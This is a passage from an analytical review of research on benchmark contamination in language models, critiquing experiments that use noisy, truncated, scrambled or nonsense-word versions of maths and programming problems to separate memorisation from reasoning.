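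Resampling of this kind also treats every response as independent. At each rate, the 300 responses for each set covered only 20 problems, with 15 responses to each, and if one model recognises a famous problem, the others probably will too. The ± figures are therefore a poor guide to how the results would change with another 20 problems.

This matters most for the result of 122 successes to none. Each exercise appeared 45 times above a rate of 0.7, so three exercises could have produced all 122 successes. Sendyka and colleagues don't report how many did. If only three of the 40 LeetCode exercises were solvable from such heavily damaged text, and age made no difference, all three would be in the old set about one time in nine. The result would then be weak evidence that age matters. With six such exercises, the figure would be about one in 100. The difference at moderate rates is more reassuring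 because it rests on more exercises.

The totals that Sendyka and colleagues report for the whole experiment, 600 damaged tasks and 3,300 responses, are also puzzling because they seem too small. The 900 attempts on each LeetCode set come from 20 exercises, three kinds of damage, three rates (0.8, 0.9 and 1.0) and five models. Over all ten rates and all three sets, the same design would produce 9,000 responses to damaged text and at least 300 more to clean text. The reported totals fit a single set of 20 problems, since 20 × 3 × 11 × 5 is 3,300 when the clean text counts as an eleventh rate.

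The most likely explanation is that they gave the total for one set by mistake. If 3,300 did cover all three sets, each would have had only about 300 attempts above 0.7, and the 13.6 percent figure would be wrong. Either way, no attempt at the new exercises succeeded above 0.7.

### Whether the new exercises were simply harder

The most serious objection to the comparison is that the models did much worse on the new exercises even when the text was clean, scoring 0.19 to 0.45 against 0.50 to 0.66 on the old ones. Dividing by the clean score removes the difference in starting level, but not every effect of difficulty. A hard exercise may depend on several unusual conditions and become unsolvable if any one is lost, while an easy one may still be solvable with half its text missing.

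Difficulty would need to have a very large effect to explain the results, though. Above a rate of 0.7, the models kept about 22 percent of their clean accuracy on the old exercises. If they had kept the same share on the new ones, they would have solved about 65 of the 900 rather than none. The models' individual results also don't suggest that low clean accuracy leads to fast decay. Claude had the lowest clean accuracy on both LeetCode sets but the latest 50% decay points. A weaker model probably solves only the easiest exercises, which survive damage best. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from five models and compares models rather than exercises.

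Part of the difference on clean text may come from memorisation. *AlgoBench* (2026), which tests whether models can adapt known programming problems, reports that GPT-4o solved 82.4 percent of original problems from 2020 but 63.8 percent of those from 2024. Its scores on altered versions of the same problems, calculated from the reported gaps, were 44.2 and 40.7 percent. So the later problems were only slightly harder for GPT-4o once it could no longer rely on the familiar version. If something similar happened at Cambridge, matching the two sets by clean accuracy would remove some of the effect the researchers were looking for.

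A better design would match the old and new exercises by how difficult people find them. Sendyka and colleagues describe the two sets as very similar in style, length and redundancy but give no measurements. They also took the old exercises from the beginning of the file, where the most famous ones are. The result therefore applies to exercises that programming sites have discussed for a decade, and a model might well handle an obscure exercise from 2016 more like a new one.

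### What two or three tests can establish

A grader that checks only two or three inputs will pass some faulty programs. LeetCode's examples for "Reverse Integer" are 123, −123 and 120. The exercise also requires a result of 0 if the reversed number is too large for 32 bits, but none of the examples tests this, so a program that ignored the rule would have counted as correct. For comparison, Li's *LeetCode-Contest*, a collection of 80 contest problems released after March 2024, averages 644 tests per problem.

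Still, such leniency can't easily explain the difference between old and new exercises. A program for the wrong exercise will seldom give the right output on even two inputs, and if lucky passes were common, some would have turned up among the 900 attempts on the new ones.

The grader may more often have made the opposite mistake of rejecting good solutions. A clean accuracy of 0.50 to 0.66 is surprisingly low for models of this generation on such well-known programming exercises. If the old set follows LeetCode's numbering, two of its exercises use linked lists, which the site's examples show as ordinary lists, and several others accept more than one correct output. A simple grader could easily reject good solutions to these. Such rejections would also help explain why models of very different size and cost scored so similarly. If the grader rejected solutions to the same exercises at every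 rate, the effect on the decay curves would mostly cancel out, but the clean scores would be a poor guide to how hard either set was.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. The five models in the Cambridge experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A reasoning model might try several readings of a garbled word and check which one makes sense, so it could solve more of the new exercises. The difference between its results on old and new exercises might then shrink even if it had memorised just as much.

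In the closest recent study, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 on four public benchmarks with light typos, changing one character in 5 to 30 percent of the words. With 10 percent of words affected, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.815. With its reasoning mode switched on, it fell further, from 0.905 to 0.758, so extra reasoning doesn't automatically make a model better at reading damaged text.

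Zhu and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that has been public since 2021, are hard to reconcile with a simple link between the age of problems and how slowly accuracy falls as noise increases. Four smaller models averaged 0.69 on clean text and 0.19 when 30 percent of the words had a typo, a relative loss of over 70 percent. The old LeetCode exercises lost 5 percent at nominally the same typo rate. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the GSM8K failures to damaged numbers, which a model can't recover from the rest of the problem. A model that had memorised the problem could supply the number, but these models have only 7 to 9 billion weights and may have stored much less of their training data. The study has no set of fresh problems, so it can't separate these possibilities.

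*LANTERN* (2026) tested noise levels of up to 50 percent, mostly on small, older models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, two versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model scored almost as well with 50 percent noise as with none. A model that gets few questions right to begin with has little accuracy to lose, so these scores don't necessarily show that the models understood the damaged questions.

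Anyone who wants to repeat the Cambridge comparison will need newer problems. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark that records when each problem appeared, but its latest release stops at April 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by models. Researchers testing models with later training cutoffs would therefore have to collect problems from more recent contests.

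The 20 exercises from March 2025 would still be useful. They were new to the five original models, but a model from 2026 has probably seen them, along with published solutions. If memorisation caused the slow decay, the newer model's accuracy should decay much more slowly on them than on equally difficult exercises from after its own cutoff. Researchers could see how time on the web affects results on the same exercises, without having to match them against famous old ones.

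## Problems cut short or stripped of their question

Truncation was one of three kinds of damage in the Cambridge experiment. Other researchers use it as a separate test for contamination, called partial-prompt completion. They give a model the first part of a benchmark problem and see whether it can produce the rest. Because the model writes out the missing text before it answers, they can check which problem it solved.

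In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the version of this test that later studies have followed. They cut each problem after 40, 60 or 80 percent of its length and gave the model only the opening, without instructions. The model continued the text by always choosing the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) rather than sampling at random. The researchers then compared the continuation with the missing text and checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the output.

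They scored the comparison in two ways. An exact match counts only if the model reproduces the missing text word for word. ROUGE-L, a measure from research on automatic summaries, gives partial credit. It uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If that series has L words, the model's continuation has c words and the missing text has r, then

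ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (c + r)

and identical texts score 1. Suppose the missing text is "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power", and a model writes 3^12 in place of 2^24 but gets everything else right. Eight of the nine words match, so ROUGE-L is 16/18, or 0.89. But the model has produced a different problem, whose answer is 5 instead of 7. A high ROUGE-L score can hide the loss of the very detail that would have been evidence of recall.

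### What Qwen could complete

The main test set was MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, restored the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly. Meta's Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, restored 3.8 percent exactly and answered 2.4 percent correctly. On 100 problems from the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen model, Qwen restored none exactly and answered 2 percent correctly.

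Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that reads only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the mathematics model, continued with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the original, and then solved the problem. The answer is 7, because 2^24 is a perfect nth power whenever n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors above 1 (2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24). Llama turned the same opening into a multiple-choice question about divisors and answered 16.

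Llama's continuation was a sensible guess, since many questions could begin this way. Nothing before the cut mentions powers or the number 24, so a model with only general knowledge would almost never arrive at this problem. Restoring it was unusual even for Qwen2.5-7B, which restored only 8.2 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 40 percent of each. The mathematics model restored 39.2 percent.

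The full results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, include two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME:

| Problem set | Exact match from 80% | Exact match from 60% | Exact match from 40% | Correct answer, full text | Correct answer from 60% | Correct answer from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| AMC | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 53.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
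| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The two AIME rows make the fairest comparison, because they come from the same exam one year apart, before and after the model's release. With the full text, the model solved four of the 30 problems from 2024 and five of the 30 from 2025. With only the first 40 percent of the text, it still solved four from 2024 but none from 2025. These counts are small, but the pattern held with 16 sampled answers per problem. Shortening the text lowered average accuracy from 18.3 to 14.2 percent on the 2024 problems and from 6.9 percent to 0 on the 2025 problems.

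Llama's 2.4 percent is a much poorer standard of comparison, because Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6 percent of MATH-500 correctly even with the full text, and truncation could hardly make it worse. The version that Meta trained to follow instructions answered 43.6 percent of the full problems correctly and 15.0 percent of those cut at 60 percent. It kept about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters. The difference is still large, but a model that shows much less sign of stored copies can also answer quite a few truncated problems.

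Restoring a problem's text doesn't show whether the model had also stored the solution. For one AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-7B restored the text and then correctly reduced the question to the square root of 324² + 432², which is 540. It could have worked this out without a stored solution. Another problem from that year asks for triples of whole numbers that satisfy two equations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored both equations, including the constants 300 and 6,000,000, and wrote a Python program to count the triples. It then gave the correct answer, 601, as the program's output, although nobody had run the program. Counting that way would mean checking some 45,000 combinations, so the number most likely came from a stored solution.

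Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. Wu and colleagues investigated why random rewards had improved Qwen's scores on MATH-500 but not Llama's. On arithmetic problems that a program generated from scratch, only correct rewards gave Qwen steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve answers it already had.

### Endings that a model can guess

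In the 80 percent column, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly, although they were newer than the model. Exact restoration therefore does not prove that a model has seen a problem. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often such false positives occur in seven models from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek's R1-Distill. All but the Olmo model are related to Qwen, but they differ in training. Anand used the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 as unseen problems, although only the 2026 ones are newer than all seven models.

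The results depended heavily on how many words were missing. After a 60 percent cut, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75, the usual threshold for suspecting memorisation, on 31.5 percent of the MATH-500 problems missing eight or fewer words and 5.5 percent of those missing 25 or more. Across the models, problems missing up to eight words made up between half and three-quarters of all those that reached the threshold.

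Length matters so much because short endings barely separate recall from good guessing. A model that guesses each missing word correctly with a probability of 0.8 will get eight in a row about 17 percent of the time, but 25 in a row only 0.4 percent of the time. A model with a good stored copy, at 0.99 per word, will get eight in a row 92 percent of the time and 25 in a row 78 percent of the time.

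On the AIME problems, no model produced an exact match from 40 or 60 percent of the text. From 80 percent, Anand found exact matches in 8.6 percent of cases overall and 6.2 percent on the 2026 problems. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is missing when a model is given 80 percent of the text. ROUGE-L was less reliable, and at the 0.75 threshold it wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of cases when models were given 60 percent of the text and 13.1 percent when they were given 80 percent.

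Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call partial-prompt completion a high-precision signal and want it in a minimum standard for reporting results. "High-precision" is too generous at an 80 percent cut. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a control. Qwen2.5-32B restored 23.1 percent of the endings exactly, and a Llama model restored 19.9 percent. They reasonably take the small difference as a sign that Qwen has no general advantage in completing text. But the Llama model appears to be Llama 3.1 8B, which came out before SimpleQA, so it must have guessed nearly a fifth of the endings.

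The same effect occurs in ordinary prose. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 50 tokens from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Half the passages were in its training data, and half came from entries dated after the training cutoff. The model produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 percent of the passages it had seen, with a false-positive rate of 1.84 percent. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 percent came from a single passage that wasn't really unseen. Testing for a longer continuation therefore detects fewer memorised passages, but each success is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

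Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The researcher scores the suspect text by how readily the model produces it, and does the same for N comparable texts that the model can't have seen. If k of the unseen texts score at least as high as the suspect, then

p = (1 + k) ÷ (N + 1)

If the suspect text were also unseen, its rank would be random, so a very small p is evidence of memorisation. With Anand's 60 AIME problems as the comparison, p could not fall below 1/61, or 1.6 percent, however striking the completion. The unseen texts must also resemble the suspect ones. AIME problems are usually longer than MATH problems, so a 60 percent cut leaves more to guess. The absence of false positives on AIME problems may therefore not extend to the shortest MATH-500 endings.

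### What counts as recall

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a method that needs no unseen texts. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that name is a common placeholder, even if the exact sentence was in its training data. They therefore count an ending as memorised only if it is likely after its own opening and much less likely after others:

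P(ending | opening) > m and P(ending | opening) ÷ P(ending) > n

Here m and n are thresholds that the researcher sets. Tiwari and colleagues estimated P(ending) by averaging the ending's probability over 5,000 random openings from the training data. In the largest models they tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that earlier methods would have classed as memorised failed the second condition. They also checked the ratio against a more direct method that takes a great deal of computation, in which they retrained a small model without each passage and measured the difference. Across 50 passages, the two results had a correlation of 0.71.

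The ratio is good at catching stock phrases, but it can mistake an ending that follows from the opening for a memorised one. One of the AMC problems that Wu and colleagues print is cut off just after it says that the taxicab distance between two points "is given". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the formula |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|. The formula is rare in ordinary text, so its ratio would be very high, but a reader could infer it from the opening because it is the definition of taxicab distance. The model then restored the rest of the question, which asks for the number of points with whole-number coordinates within a distance of 20 from the origin. A reader could not infer the 20 from the opening.

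Stock phrases were the less common cause of false alarms in Anand's audit, even though one of them, "Express your answer as a common fraction," occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2. Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. The resemblance was close enough to explain only 21 percent of the flags, below the 30 percent Anand had predicted before running the experiment. More often, the opening of a problem determined its ending, for example when the last words repeated a quantity already defined.

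Anand therefore compared models on the same problem. If an ending follows from the opening, models from other families should supply it too. A flag counted as specific to one model if that model scored at least 0.75 and the median score of the other families was below 0.5. At a 60 percent cut, this test reduced the flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6 to 11.4 percent of MATH-500. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family, at most 1.6 percent remained. The test would also discard a problem that every family had memorised, so it is better at showing that Qwen2.5 is unusual than at measuring total contamination.

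Predictable endings can explain only part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6 percent. About 36 percent of MATH-500 problems have endings of eight or fewer words after a 60 percent cut. Even if Qwen had guessed all of those, it would still have restored some 93 problems with longer endings. The number it restored without guessing is probably much higher, because Llama restored only 19 problems of any length. Recall is by far the best explanation for most of Qwen's exact matches.

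### Models that don't complete the text

A model that fails this test may still have trained on the problems. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on the output of a larger model, a process called distillation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 54.6 percent of MATH-500 exactly at a 60 percent cut, but Anand found exact matches for only 2.6 percent with the distilled model. Anand suggests that it may have lost the ability to recite the problems while still benefiting from having seen them, though the audit can't confirm this.

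Results from Wu and colleagues make that suggestion more plausible. They tested Qwen3-14B before and after post-training, and both versions answered 74.0 percent of the full MATH-500 problems correctly. At a 60 percent cut, the model restored 43.6 percent of the problems exactly before post-training and 7.4 percent after. Post-training may have weakened the stored copies, or only made the model less inclined to continue an unfinished text. The post-trained version also answered half as many of the truncated problems (24.8 percent compared with 49.6), which fits either explanation.

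Refusal to continue is a particular problem with today's leading models. *KMMMU* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, gave three frontier models the first 35 percent of each question, and they usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation. The paper reports no strong evidence of memorisation, which is fair, but the result is also little evidence against memorisation. Clearer instructions may help. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) told nine models that the text was the beginning of a riddle and supplied 40 percent of it. Average ROUGE-L scores ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6, and all nine models completed the well-known riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears."

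A model can't necessarily recite a problem just because it is in the training data. Anand took a 15-word stretch from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough and searched for it in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. He found 183 of the 346 stretches, typically with three occurrences each. Three copies may be too few, since the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained showed little effect from MATH problems until they had seen far more copies. Olmo 3's developers had also removed benchmark problems from some of its later training data. Olmo 3's few flags showed no sign of correlating with which problems were in OLMo 2's data.

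A stricter test leaves the target problem out of the prompt entirely, so a model can't reproduce it by guessing a predictable ending. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models, which have had no post-training, a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. The paper counted another test problem as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 80.1 percent of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. On a coding benchmark, it also reproduced the misspelling "examble", which it could not have worked out from programming knowledge.

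None of the four models wrote out any MATH-500 problems in this test. They may not have memorised any, but the method works best when a model has memorised a benchmark file in order. MATH-500 is a selection from a larger collection, so a model could have memorised many of its problems without memorising their order in the file.

### Removing the question

In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) removed only the final question from GSM8K problems, rather than cutting each problem at a fixed point. The models still had all the facts but weren't told what to calculate. Thirteen models still gave the reference answer in 20 to 37 percent of cases. GPT-4o did best, at 36.6 percent, compared with 96.3 percent on the full problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models rely on memory or pattern matching instead of mathematical reasoning, and that the problems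 may have leaked into their training data.

This experiment gives little evidence that GSM8K has leaked, though leakage is possible, as ERNIE shows. In one problem, Josh decides to flip a house. He buys it for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150 percent. The missing question asks for his profit. People flip houses to make a profit, and the text supplies exactly the figures needed to calculate one. An increase of 150 percent on $80,000 is $120,000, so the house is now worth $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, so his profit is $70,000, which is the reference answer.

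The problem is also ambiguous because the 150 percent could apply to the $130,000 he has spent. Google's small Gemma 2 2B read it that way and answered $65,000 when it was given the question and an irrelevant extra sentence. Remembering the solution might help a model choose the intended reading, but the problem is ambiguous whether or not the question is included.

The stripped problems that Sun and colleagues print with correct answers are just as easy to complete. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so the obvious question is how much she earns, which is $18. In another, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The most natural question is the distance between the stops, which is 25 miles. The models reasoned the same way as on the full problems, which Sun and colleagues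 take as a sign of memory, but a model that had correctly guessed the question would do the same calculation.

The similarity between the models also suggests that memory isn't the main cause. Without the question, each of the 13 models kept between 30 and 40 percent of its accuracy on the full problems. They come from five companies and range from models with about 1.5 billion weights to OpenAI's o3. If they were mainly recalling stored copies, their results would probably differ much more, as Qwen's and Llama's did on truncated MATH-500 problems. The simpler explanation is that in roughly a third of GSM8K problems, the facts make the question obvious. Sun and colleagues didn't run this test on newly written problems, which could have shown whether memory was responsible.

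GSM8K itself contains problems that would make a better test. In one, Rosie runs at 10 miles per hour for three hours and then at 5 miles per hour, and the question in the final sentence is how far she can run in seven hours. Without that sentence, the total time is missing, so nobody can work out the answer, 50 miles. In another, Melanie sells vacuum cleaners at three houses, and the fact that she has five left appears only in the final sentence. Models that reliably gave the reference answers to such problems without the last sentence would almost certainly be recalling them. Sun and colleagues don't report separate results for these problems, but anyone with the models' answers could calculate them.

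## Corrupted text that no model had seen before

The Cambridge models could solve damaged copies of new exercises only up to a noise rate of about 0.7. Other models have succeeded on new prose, which they also could not have recalled, even when the text looked hopeless to most readers.

### Scrambled letters

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters inside words and asked models to restore the original sentences. To keep memorised text out of the test, they took most of their material from RealtimeQA, which publishes weekly questions about the news. These questions were dated between 17 March and 4 August 2023, and the version of GPT-4 they tested was dated 14 March.

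In the mildest condition, the first and last letters of every word stayed in place. In a harder one, only the first letter did, and in the hardest, all the letters could move. Numbers written in digits stayed unchanged. One fully scrambled sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna". GPT-4 correctly restored the sentence, which said that Jon Rahm had won the 2023 Masters Tournament.

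Cao and colleagues scored the results by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The recovery rate is the share of that distance that the model removes:

recovery rate = 1 − (distance from restored text to original ÷ distance from scrambled text to original)

A perfect restoration scores 100 percent, and a model that makes the text worse scores below zero. The fully scrambled sentences were on average about 135 edits away from the originals. GPT-4 brought this down to between five and six, a reduction of over 95 percent. The other models did much worse once the first and last letters moved too (recovery rates in percent, without worked examples in the prompt):

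| Model | First and last letters kept | First letter kept | All letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 96 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91 | 86 | 78 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82 | 70 | 19 |
| Falcon-180B | 83 | 58 | below 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71 | 42 | below 0 |

Scrambled text is less damaged than it looks, because each word keeps all its letters and most English words have no anagram that is also a word. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) measured how often different words become indistinguishable when their letters are reordered. Such words are fairly rare in English, and their meanings usually differ enough for context to show which one is intended. In the golf sentence, "wno" could be "won", "own" or "now", but only "won" makes sense between a golfer and a tournament.

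Models can also learn to read scrambled text as a general skill. Cao and colleagues scrambled some of the words in Wikipedia articles unrelated to the test questions, then trained Llama 2 13B further on those articles. The model improved on every scrambled test, and with all letters shuffled it outscored Falcon-180B, which is about 14 times its size.

In a second task, GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions about the news, each with a short passage of evidence. It got 97.7 percent right when the passage was clean and 93.4 percent when it was fully scrambled. But it also got 62.1 percent right when random letters replaced the passage, so it must have worked out many answers from the question and the options, even though the questions were new. The restored sentences are better evidence of reconstruction, because a model can't produce them by choosing the likeliest of a few options.

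A model can understand a scrambled problem and still get the answer wrong. Cao and colleagues also scrambled questions from AQuA-RAT, an older public set of mathematics problems. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9 to 64.2 percent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 52.8 to 29.9 percent. In one answer printed in the paper, GPT-4 understood a scrambled problem about a train that slows down in the rain, but then multiplied 7.5 by 1.33 and got 11.25 instead of 10. GPT-4 may have seen this problem before, since it was public, but if it had memorized the answer, it didn't use it.

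Later models are also good at reading scrambled text. In *Mind Scramble* (2024), Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 largely kept their accuracy on yes-or-no questions when the words in the task description were scrambled. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Word Form Matters* that newer Llama models identified scrambled words almost as well without the surrounding sentence as with it. They concluded that these models rely mainly on a word's form rather than its context. But all their target words had at least ten letters and kept the first and last in place, so the models may have had little need for context.

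Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every letter as a way to stop people from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. With one invisible character after each visible one, DeepSeek's reasoning model still solved 88.5 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 94.4 percent on clean text. With three, it solved 70.6 percent. The 2026 version, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, adds shuffled words and reports that many models keep notable performance even when nearly every word is scrambled. GSM8K is public, so models may have solved some of its arithmetic problems partly by recalling them.

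### Nonsense words in place of real ones

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced the content words with invented ones but kept the original word endings. In a larger follow-up study, *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) turned "A boy walked into a store", for example, into "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". Words such as "the", "into" and "she" stay, along with punctuation, capitals and numbers. Each invented word stands for the same original throughout, so the reader can see when a word recurs but not what it means.

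One of the texts explains that American federal law overrides state law. Its nonsense version begins "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Gemini recovered the legal principle almost perfectly, but it replaced the original's example, a Massachusetts law about hearing-aid labels, with one about cigarette warnings.

The researchers then replaced every content word in the passage with BLANK, which also hid the repetitions. Gemini 3 Pro again recovered the principle, and this time it correctly named Massachusetts, though it still wrote about cigarettes. It may have taken both details from a more famous case rather than recalled the original passage. In 2001, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law overrode Massachusetts rules on cigarette advertising.

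The legal passage may have been in the training data, so the researchers also used texts too new to be in it. One was the football report in which Gemini restored the statistics but named the wrong teams. Another was a Reddit post in which someone who had bought ontbijtspek, a Dutch bacon, asked whether people in the Netherlands eat it raw. The bacon was labeled as smoked, but the instructions on the package were to "heat thoroughly".

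A model translated the nonsense version into a post about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe to eat in the United States. The translation kept the apologetic opening, the shopping trip with a partner, the tasting before anyone had read the label and the contradictory advice online. When the researchers gave it the Netherlands as a hint, the model wrote about rookvlees, a Dutch smoked beef, which was much closer to the original post but still the wrong meat.

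Neither version recovered "heat thoroughly", the most useful evidence in the post because it bears directly on whether the bacon is safe to eat raw. Someone who answered the model's second version would give advice about a different product, without knowing about the warning on the package.

The hint helped because it ruled out most of the foods that would otherwise fit. A request for Python code helps with a damaged LeetCode exercise in a similar way, by indicating what kind of text to look for. The models in the Cambridge experiment had this help with both old and new exercises, so it can't explain why their results differed between the two.

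### The larger study

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas compared each translation with its original using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and identical texts get a similarity score of 1. Lupyan and Yang used the same measure to test OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction.

The translations scored 0.59 on average and ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. Comparing each translation with a random other passage from the same genre gave a baseline of 0.43. If the scale is even, the average translation was a little over a quarter of the way from an unrelated passage to a perfect copy. That is impressive for text with no content words, but many translations must have been a long way from the original.

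In one of the printed examples, the original describes an old mare grazing in a little pasture on a hillside, but the translation, with a score of 0.64, describes a young person playing at a spot by the path. The score may cover the longer passage rather than this sentence alone. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that in the middle of the range, a translation with the right gist and many wrong details scores about the same as one with the wrong gist and a few correct details.

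To test whether having seen a text before helps a model, the researchers paired each of nine unpublished student essays with a text on the same topic from a source known to be in OpenAI's training data. The essays scored 0.61 and the familiar texts 0.69, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only nine pairs, the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage for familiar texts. But it shows that GPT-5.1 can recover much of the meaning of a text it has never seen.

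The best-restored essay scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia passage on the same topic scored 0.54. The model translated one of the essay's sentences as "we meet a man, Chow, who moves into an apartment building with his wife", where the original had introduced Chow Mo-wan, who moves into an apartment downtown with his spouse. Nobody could work out the name Chow from grammar alone. But Chow Mo-wan is the main character of Wong Kar-wai's film *In the Mood for Love*, so even though the essay was new, the model could have recognised the plot and supplied the name.

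The model perfectly restored only texts from its training data. Its version of the opening of *Great Expectations* scored 0.99 and recovered the narrator's surname, Pirrip, which the nonsense version had replaced with "Strizz". Lupyan and Yang argue that this should be impossible for a system that merely parrots text, whether or not it has read the novel. Recognising a novel from its grammar is more than parroting, but the model could only have got the name Pirrip by recalling the book.

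The researchers also varied which parts of the text they left intact. Removing auxiliary verbs, prepositions, most punctuation, or capitals and numbers made the translations worse. Replacing every content word with BLANK made no difference on average, although the results varied more and some passages became unrecoverable. Nouns were among the hardest words to restore, while common verbs such as "think", "know" and "want" were among the easiest. The errors in the earlier examples fit this pattern, since the wrong teams, foods and products were all nouns.

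Lupyan and Yang report that only reasoning models succeed at this, while base models fail and ordinary instruction-trained models do badly. None of the five Cambridge models was a reasoning model, so a current model might reconstruct more of the new exercises than they did.

Lupyan and Yang did not test people on the same passages, but they describe doing so as a clear next step. They report an earlier experiment in which adults were exposed once to a children's story of about 600 words, with nonsense in place of the content words. Afterwards, 38 percent correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket". None of the people who answered without the story chose it. People can evidently learn more from such texts than they expect, but nobody knows how close they could come to the models' performance if they had plenty of time and could keep the text in front of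 them.

### Why the gist isn't enough

In a mathematics or programming problem, one wrong detail can change the answer. If a model restores the median exercise but reads "median" as "maximum", its answer for the lists [1, 3] and [2] will be 3 instead of 2. Several details usually have to be right. If an answer depends on five of them and a model restores each correctly with a probability of 0.9, it will get all five right only 59 percent of the time.

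Zhu and colleagues attributed most of the GSM8K failures to damaged numbers. They took problems that four smaller models had solved on clean text and swapped neighbouring characters in about 10 percent of the words. The models then answered wrongly 77 percent of the time when the swaps damaged a number, compared with 33 percent when they didn't. A misspelt word usually looks wrong, but if 48 becomes 84, the number itself doesn't show the change.

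Zhu and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences to problems, then damaged either those sentences or the information needed for the solution. Damaging the necessary information lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, while damaging the irrelevant sentences lowered it by 2.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

In the invisible-character experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B often wrote out a cleaned-up version of the problem before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues found that the model answered correctly 93 percent of the time when this version preserved the meaning, and 28 percent of the time when it contained errors or left out something critical. Even if problems that are easy to read are also easier to solve, that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

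Knowledge of language does little to help a model recover details that the surrounding text doesn't determine. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from images, on ordinary documents and on random strings of letters. In its most compressed mode, the model's precision was about 90 percent on the documents but about 20 percent on the random strings. The numbers in a mathematics problem are more like the random strings.

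The main nonsense-word experiments left numbers intact, so they didn't test the kind of detail that matters most in mathematics. A model that reconstructs text this well may be able to solve a standard exercise if the numbers and any unusual conditions are still legible.

### Whether pattern matching counts as intelligence

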